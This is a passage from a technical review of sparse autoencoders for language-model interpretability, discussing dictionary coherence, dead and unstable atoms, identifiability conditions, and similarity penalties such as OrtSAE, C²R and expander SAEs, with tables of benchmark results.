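| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

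The elastic net design usually kept more atoms alive than TopK, but it had more dead atoms on Pythia with 16 active features. It always explained less of the variance, and on Llama it explained 20% compared with TopK's 51%. More living atoms do not clearly make up for a drop that large.

The coherence of the learned dictionaries is also inconclusive. On Pythia, with 16 or 32 active features, the elastic net lowered the highest similarity from 0.99 to between 0.94 and 0.96, but it raised the 90th percentile from 0.33 to between 0.63 and 0.69. The paper treats a high 90th percentile as good on Pythia but a low one as good on Llama, where the elastic net had the lower value.

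The true features of language models are unknown, so these experiments don't show that close features cause dead atoms there. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where activations with lower effective rank had more dead features. The attention outputs of every layer and the outputs of the last two feed-forward (MLP) layers had low effective rank and many dead features. This is the effective rank of the activations, not of a dictionary, and it could be low because the concepts lie close together or because a few directions have much more variance than the rest.

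### Atoms that fail to reappear

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied atoms that depend on the random seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 64 active at a time.

They took one SAE and checked whether each of its atoms reappeared in the other 95 SAEs. An atom reappears in another SAE if some atom there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Atoms that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs count as stable, and those that reappeared in at most 5% count as unstable. About 52% of the atoms were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which had levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

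Gerasimov and colleagues then computed the effective rank of each group separately. Group size matters here, because a group's effective rank can't exceed its number of atoms and tends to rise as the group grows. In 768 dimensions, 768 random atoms would have an effective rank of about 618, while 2,000 would have about 726. Stable atoms outnumbered unstable ones by five to one, so they would have scored higher even if both groups had been random. To remove this advantage, Gerasimov and colleagues drew 50 random subsets from each larger group, all the size of the smallest group, and averaged the results:

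| Share of other SAEs in which the atoms reappear | Effective rank | Share of the 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 451 | 0.59 |
| At most 5% | 498 | 0.65 |
| At least 95% | 621 | 0.81 |
| At least 99% | 617 | 0.80 |

Unstable atoms are therefore more concentrated, but they still spread over hundreds of directions. They needn't be close to one another, since atoms spread evenly over 500 dimensions are almost perpendicular. So this result is compatible with Lim and colleagues' finding that atoms with close neighbours tend to be more stable.

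The unstable atoms of different runs also occupied similar regions. A classifier trained to recognise them by direction in one SAE did almost as well in another, with an F1 score of around 0.7 (1 is perfect). The strongest singular directions of one run's unstable atoms captured much of the other runs' unstable atoms. Some overlap is inevitable, since any 500 of the 768 dimensions contain 65% of a random atom's squared length on average. The classifier is better evidence because it had to separate unstable atoms from the rest.

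Unstable features mattered less to the network. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. But the unstable features weren't pure noise. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from atoms that had reappeared often and trained it briefly, some of its atoms moved towards less reproducible directions, presumably because this improved the reconstruction.

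### Twenty features in a plane

To see how individual atoms could fail to reproduce even when the region they lie in does, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each activation was a sum of eight features. With twenty directions in a plane, at least one pair must be within 18° of each other, a cosine of at least 0.95.

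TopK SAEs recovered the eighty general features almost perfectly in every run. The atoms for the other twenty matched the true features poorly and reappeared only about 25% of the time. Together, though, these atoms spanned subspaces that were more similar across runs than chance would produce. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can recover the right subspace but learn arbitrary directions within it. A few atoms can describe any point in a plane, so the reconstruction loss barely favors the twenty true features.

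But arbitrary choice within the plane can't be the whole explanation. In a plane, an atom has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a quarter of all directions. If another run had ten atoms at random angles in the plane, an atom in the plane would match at least one of them about 95% of the time. A match rate of 25% suggests that many of the learned atoms pointed partly out of the plane, mixing the twenty features with others.

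The activations contained more information about the twenty features than the SAE used. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracted the contributions of the other active features, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the unstable atoms they replaced. But retraining the encoder with the new atoms didn't increase the variance explained, so the improvement wouldn't have been detectable from reconstruction error.

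Gerasimov and colleagues say that this experiment shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't show that all unstable atoms in language models arise this way.

### What recovery requires

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an SAE is identifiable, meaning that independent training runs produce nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. Runs that agree on the atoms can still disagree on the codes. If four atoms lie in one plane, an input in that plane can have several exact codes that use two atoms each, and two encoders could return different ones.

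The coherence guarantee covers too few active features to help, so Nelson and colleagues use a condition called restricted isometry. It requires the squared length of a reconstruction to be close to the sum of its squared coefficients:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

When $\delta$ is below 1, the left-hand inequality prevents two different codes from having the same reconstruction, because *D* would then map their nonzero difference to zero. The classical condition covers every combination of a given number of atoms, so it is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations formed by pooling the active features of two inputs in the data.

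This version still limits the coherence of the whole dictionary. If two atoms with cosine *c* have coefficients 1 and −1, their combination has squared length $2 - 2c$ instead of 2, so $\delta$ must be at least *c*. The theorem also assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur on separate inputs with no active features in common. Pooling those inputs puts both atoms in one combination, so $\delta$ can't be smaller than the dictionary's coherence.

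Under these assumptions, two SAEs with low reconstruction error must have similar atoms and codes. A further assumption requires the coefficients to vary enough. (Nelson and colleagues found their original version of it too weak while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and replaced it.)

Trained SAEs come close to the condition only on average. For each input, Nelson and colleagues took the 80 features with the largest scores, twice the number normally active, and summed each atom's squared cosines with the other 79. For random atoms in 768 dimensions, the sum would average about 0.10. For TopK, it averaged 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.16 on DINOv2. For the iSAE, which adds a penalty on this sum, the averages were 0.11 and 0.13.

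But $\delta$ depends on the worst combination of atoms, and a few near-duplicates may not show up in an average. Even 80 random atoms have a $\delta$ of about 0.75. The theorem also requires a small error on almost every input, while the SAEs trained on real activations left 15% to 24% of the squared length unexplained. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that their atoms or codes are reproducible.

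### Low coherence when the true features are close

SAEs can fail to recover the true features even when those features aren't close together. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, where a few pairs would have cosines near 0.5 by chance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, although TopK recovered nearly all of them in one setting. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested features that tend to occur together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and the median best cosine was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. Dead or unreliable atoms are therefore weak evidence that the true features are close.

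The effect of closeness is clearer when the true features change and the training recipe stays the same. Nelson and colleagues compared 4,096 random features with 4,096 features grouped in clusters. An SAE that allows negative coefficients had a stability of 0.94 on the random features and 0.80 on the clustered ones. On the clustered features, they also tested the iSAE's penalty and a five-step encoder:

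| Design | Error | Similarity among the 80 atoms | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.80 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.84 |
| With the penalty and a five-step encoder | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.93 |

The SAE with the least similar atoms had a similarity of 0.095, slightly below the value for random atoms, even though the true features were clustered. The five-step version had more than twice that similarity, but it reconstructed the data far better and was more stable. The SAE with the lower similarity probably separated atoms that should have been close, although Nelson and colleagues don't report how well the atoms matched the true features, and the encoder influences which 80 atoms enter the measurement.

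A dictionary can even have low coherence and perfect reconstruction when the true features are all similar. In the data Chaudhry and colleagues generated with $\rho = 0.9$, each true feature is a private direction plus a component along *v*. An SAE could learn *v* as one atom and the 1,024 private directions as separate atoms. It would reconstruct every activation exactly with 17 active features instead of 16, and its coherence would be about 0.3 instead of at least 0.9. Neither the reconstruction nor the coherence would show that the true features share a component.

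## Lowering coherence by design

If high coherence is a sign of wasted capacity, SAEs that keep their atoms dissimilar should learn better features. Most designs that test this add a penalty on similar atoms to the training loss, and one fixes in advance which entries of each atom can be non-zero. The penalties make atoms much less similar while barely worsening reconstruction. It is less clear whether the lower similarity causes the improvement in features, or whether pushing atoms apart is safe when the network's concepts lie close together.

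### Two similar concepts under a cap

Suppose a network represents two concepts as directions with a cosine of 0.8, or 37° apart. If the cosine between atoms is capped at 0.5, atoms must be at least 60° apart, so the dictionary can't contain both directions.

Training could lower coherence by tilting the atoms apart. If each atom moves 11.6° outwards in the plane of the two concepts, its cosine with its own concept is still 0.98, and using one atom per concept leaves 4% of the squared length unexplained. Reconstructing the first concept exactly takes both atoms, with coefficients of 0.86 and 0.23, so the second feature is weakly active on inputs that contain only the first concept.

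Alternatively, training could move the shared part into a third atom that points midway between the concepts. This atom holds 90% of each concept's squared length. The concepts' own atoms hold the remainders and point in opposite directions, which satisfies a cap on the signed cosine but violates one on the absolute cosine. Reconstruction is exact, but each concept needs two active features. Switching off only the first concept's own atom would remove 10% of that concept's squared length.

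The third atom helps if the shared part is a concept. For "king" and "queen" it might be royalty, which the network may well use elsewhere. A cap on the cosine between atoms also helps against feature absorption when the parent and child concepts are perpendicular. A cap of 0.5 allows the correct atoms but rules out an absorbing atom halfway between them, because its cosine with the parent is 0.71.

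A coherence cap works worse for continuous families of features. Under a cap of 0.5, a circle of directions has room for only six atoms. If one atom is active at a time, up to 25% of a vector's squared length is left unexplained. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes that concepts in a hierarchy are perpendicular across levels but can be similar within a level. If so, a cap on all pairs would prevent absorption between parents and children but distort siblings.

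A penalty is softer than a cap, since training can keep two atoms close if separating them would raise the reconstruction error too much. Tilting an atom away from its concept's direction raises the average error more when the concept occurs often, so a penalty that treats all atoms alike will distort rare concepts the most. Choi and colleagues' penalty applies only to atoms active on the same input. It would therefore not push apart the atoms for two close concepts that never occur together, as long as the SAE doesn't activate both atoms on the same input.

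### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added a penalty on nearest-neighbour similarity to the BatchTopK design. (The name is short for orthogonal SAE.) At each training step, they divide the atoms at random into *K* equal chunks $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and compute

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_c|} \sum_{i \in C_c} \Big(\max_{j \in C_c,\, j \ne i} \cos(D_i, D_j)\Big)^2$$

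This is the average squared cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour in the same chunk. The cosine is signed, so opposite atoms can coexist.

Comparing all 65,536 atoms with one another would take 4.3 billion cosines per step. Splitting them into eight chunks of 8,192 and comparing atoms only within each chunk cuts this to an eighth. Larger dictionaries get more chunks of the same size, so the number of cosines grows in proportion to the number of atoms instead of its square. Two near-duplicates land in the same chunk about once in eight steps, or about 30,000 times over a training run of 500 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight. The results were similar, and training took 11% longer than for BatchTopK.

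Their main experiments used layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. With 70 active features, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than BatchTopK and preserved the model's predictions about equally well. At layer 20 of two models, again with 70 active features, they obtained these values:

| Model | Design | Variance explained | Average nearest-neighbour similarity | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal |
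|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 78.4% | 0.549 | 0.371 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 70.4% | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.149 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
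| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.107 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

The last column measures how well switching off a few features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and higher is better. On other downstream tasks, OrtSAE performed slightly better than BatchTopK or about the same.

Random atoms would have an average nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.09 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 0.07 in Llama's 4,096. OrtSAE comes close to these values, and its explained variance is less than one percentage point below BatchTopK's. Most of the similarity between BatchTopK's atoms was therefore unnecessary for reconstruction.

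### Whether lower similarity reduces absorption

The SAE design with the least similar atoms does not have the least absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have more similar atoms than OrtSAE on both models, but much less absorption and better removal of spurious correlations. They have no similarity penalty, yet their atoms are still less similar than BatchTopK's, possibly because fewer of them absorb others. If so, the lower similarity results from the reduced absorption rather than causing it.

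A comparison within OrtSAE is stronger evidence that the penalty reduces absorption. Using more chunks weakens the penalty, because an atom's nearest neighbour is less often in the same chunk. When Korznikov and colleagues went from 4 chunks to 64, the average similarity rose from about 0.10 to 0.20, and absorption rose too. The penalty may reduce absorption by adding to the loss for tilted, absorbing atoms.

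A separate group, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trained OrtSAE as a baseline on the same layer of Gemma. OrtSAE again preserved the language model's performance. Jin and colleagues object that its uniform penalty can push rare or newly forming features away from valid directions. Their own penalty depends on activity as well as similarity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C^2R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2 \,\big(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\big)$$

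Here $j(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of atom *i*, $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative, and $z_i$ lists feature *i*'s coefficients across a batch of inputs. If one feature has coefficient 1 on 100 inputs, its norm is 10. Two features that divide those inputs equally have norms of about 7.1 each, or 14.1 together, so the penalty favours a single feature over two that split its inputs.

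This only partly answers the objection about rare features. The norm grows with the square root of how often a feature is active, whereas the reconstruction error from a tilted atom grows in direct proportion to it. The penalty is therefore still stronger for rare features, relative to the reconstruction error that keeps their atoms from tilting. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

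C²R had less absorption and splitting than OrtSAE, though its atoms were only marginally less similar to one another, so the extra improvement probably comes from the pressure on the coefficients. Jin and colleagues also prove that the norms discourage absorption in a pair of features, but only above a threshold. For the median pair in their SAEs, this threshold was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

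Two further variants show more clearly that absorption can fall while similarity between atoms rises. One removed the weight $\rho_i^2$, and the other applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours. Both sharply reduced absorption but made the atoms more similar and harmed reconstruction.

### Scores that reward separation itself

Several of OrtSAE's reported gains come from the directions of its atoms, which the penalty changes directly. One is a 15% lower composition rate. This measure adapts a method that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to show that atoms often break down into simpler parts. The method trains a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. Korznikov and colleagues used a meta-SAE with a quarter as many atoms as the original SAE and about four active at a time, and treated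 poor reconstruction as a sign that the original atoms were already simple. But a meta-SAE would also reconstruct random atoms poorly, so a low composition rate doesn't show that atoms match simple concepts.

The claim that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features has a similar weakness. In OrtSAE, 9% of atoms had a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK atom, while 1.5% of BatchTopK atoms had a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE atom. Almost any random atom would pass this test, so the 9% could include directions with no particular meaning as well as new concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found OrtSAE's features about as easy to interpret as BatchTopK's, but they tested a random sample of all features, not the distinct ones.

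One of their examples resembles the helpful outcome for "king" and "queen". A BatchTopK atom for the word "Queen" is almost exactly a weighted sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for the same word and one for royal titles. Their analysis covered only atoms that such a sum matched with a cosine similarity above 0.95, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

Absorption and the downstream tasks are fairer tests because they examine what the features do, but equal scores on them are weak evidence that atoms still point at the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs whose atoms stayed at their random starting directions during training. These SAEs preserved the language model's predictions only modestly less well than fully trained SAEs, and scored 3–8% lower on sparse probing with five features. SAEs whose atoms could move only slightly preserved predictions about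 as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better.

### Penalties on all pairs and on the encoder

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) penalized the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of atoms, which they estimated from 1,024 random atoms at each step. For atoms of length 1, this sum is lowest when all the singular values are equal, so the penalty encourages high stable rank. Like stable rank, the penalty can miss duplicates if every atom has the same number of copies.

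They applied this penalty to an SAE with 65,536 atoms, inserted the SAE into Gemma 2 2B, and retrained parts of the language model around it. Then they swapped the feature for one man's first name with the feature for another while the model solved arithmetic word problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and the model's accuracy hardly changed.

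This evaluation doesn't depend on the atoms' geometry, but its results are mixed. The two weaker penalties also lowered the similarity between atoms and raised the share of correct names, but they preserved the rest of the answer less well than using no penalty. Miller and colleagues had to find the name features separately in each SAE, so some SAEs may have had better ones. The language model also adapted to the SAE, so the experiment shows that a model can work with well-separated atoms, but not that such atoms describe the original model.

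A penalty can also target confusion between features without moving their atoms. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes overlap between one feature's encoder weights and another feature's atom. Two atoms can stay similar if their encoder weights distinguish them, as in the earlier example with cosine 0.9. Such a penalty can't reach zero in an overcomplete dictionary. The paper applies it to the top level of a two-level SAE and reports that it greatly reduces dead atoms.

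### Expander SAEs

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) restricts the dictionary before training. A random mask gives each atom only *q* entries that can be non-zero, and training adjusts only those. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder.

Two atoms can have a non-zero inner product only if they share a coordinate. The mask is an expander if small sets of atoms share few coordinates. More precisely, any set of up to *k* + 1 atoms must cover at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times as many different coordinates as it has non-zero entries. Let $\beta$ be $\sqrt{q}$ times the largest absolute entry in the dictionary, so $\beta = 1$ if all non-zero entries have the same size.

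No entry exceeds $\beta/\sqrt{q}$, so each shared coordinate adds at most $\beta^2/q$ to the similarity of two atoms. One atom and *r* others have $q(r+1)$ non-zero entries, of which at most $\varepsilon q(r+1)$ are repeats. The cumulative coherence therefore satisfies

$$\mu_1(r) \le \beta^2 \varepsilon\,(r+1) \qquad \text{for } r \le k$$

Tropp's condition then guarantees that Orthogonal Matching Pursuit recovers every sum of *k* atoms if $\beta^2\varepsilon(2k+1) < 1$. Mendoza-Smith also proves that codes with *k* active features are unique if $2\beta^2\varepsilon < 1$ holds for sets of up to 2*k* atoms. Both results assume that the activation is an exact sum of *k* atoms.

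The trained SAEs are far from meeting these conditions, and Mendoza-Smith presents the theorems only as motivation. With 64 active features, the recovery guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.8%. For SAEs on Pythia-70M with seven non-zero entries per atom, 36% of the active atoms' entries were repeats on a typical input, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the fraction of repeats in the worst set of atoms.

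A sparse mask doesn't necessarily lower coherence either. If 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions each have seven non-zero entries, about 91% of pairs share no non-zero coordinate, so they are exactly perpendicular. But if the entries have equal size and random signs, about a hundred pairs should have an absolute cosine of 3/7 (0.43). An ordinary random dictionary of this size would have a coherence of only about 0.23.

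The clearest benefit is storage. On Pythia-70M with 64 active features, the results were:

| Non-zero entries per atom | Reduction in decoder values | Relative error | Performance recovered | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73-fold | 0.541 | 0.817 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 10-fold | 0.489 | 0.859 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 2.6-fold | 0.415 | 0.902 | 0.7% |
| 512, tied encoder | None | 0.388 | 0.937 | 0.3% |
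| 512, separate encoder | None | 0.342 | 0.947 | 0.6% |

Performance recovered is 1 if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with the original activations, and 0 if it does no better than with the activations set to zero. At 200 entries per atom, over half of the extra error comes from tying the encoder to the decoder rather than from the mask.

On Qwen2.5-3B, using seven entries per atom cut the number of decoder values 293-fold and kept 84% of the performance that the ordinary SAE recovered. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same setting kept just over 60%. Ordinary SAEs with fewer atoms but the same number of decoder values usually did better than expander SAEs on both models, though expander SAEs did better on Pythia-70M.

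Interpretability fell only under the tightest restriction. Two language models rated 25 features from each design on a five-point scale for how clearly each feature's examples shared a theme. The models were not told which design a feature came from. The average rating was 3.59 for the ordinary SAE, 3.72 with 200 entries per atom and 2.83 with seven.

As a control, Mendoza-Smith divided the coordinates into separate blocks and confined each atom to one block. With seven entries per atom, about 56 atoms share each seven-dimensional block. If those atoms were random, some pairs would have cosines above 0.9, so coherence would be high. The error was still slightly lower than with the expander mask, at 0.531 compared with 0.541.

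With 200 entries per atom, the blocks did much worse. The error rose from 0.415 to 0.518, and the share of dead atoms from 0.7% to 6.2%. Mendoza-Smith attributes the dead atoms to the lack of variety in the mask, since only two blocks fit. But two blocks of 200 also leave 112 of the 512 coordinates uncovered by any atom, which could explain the higher error regardless of how similar the atoms are.
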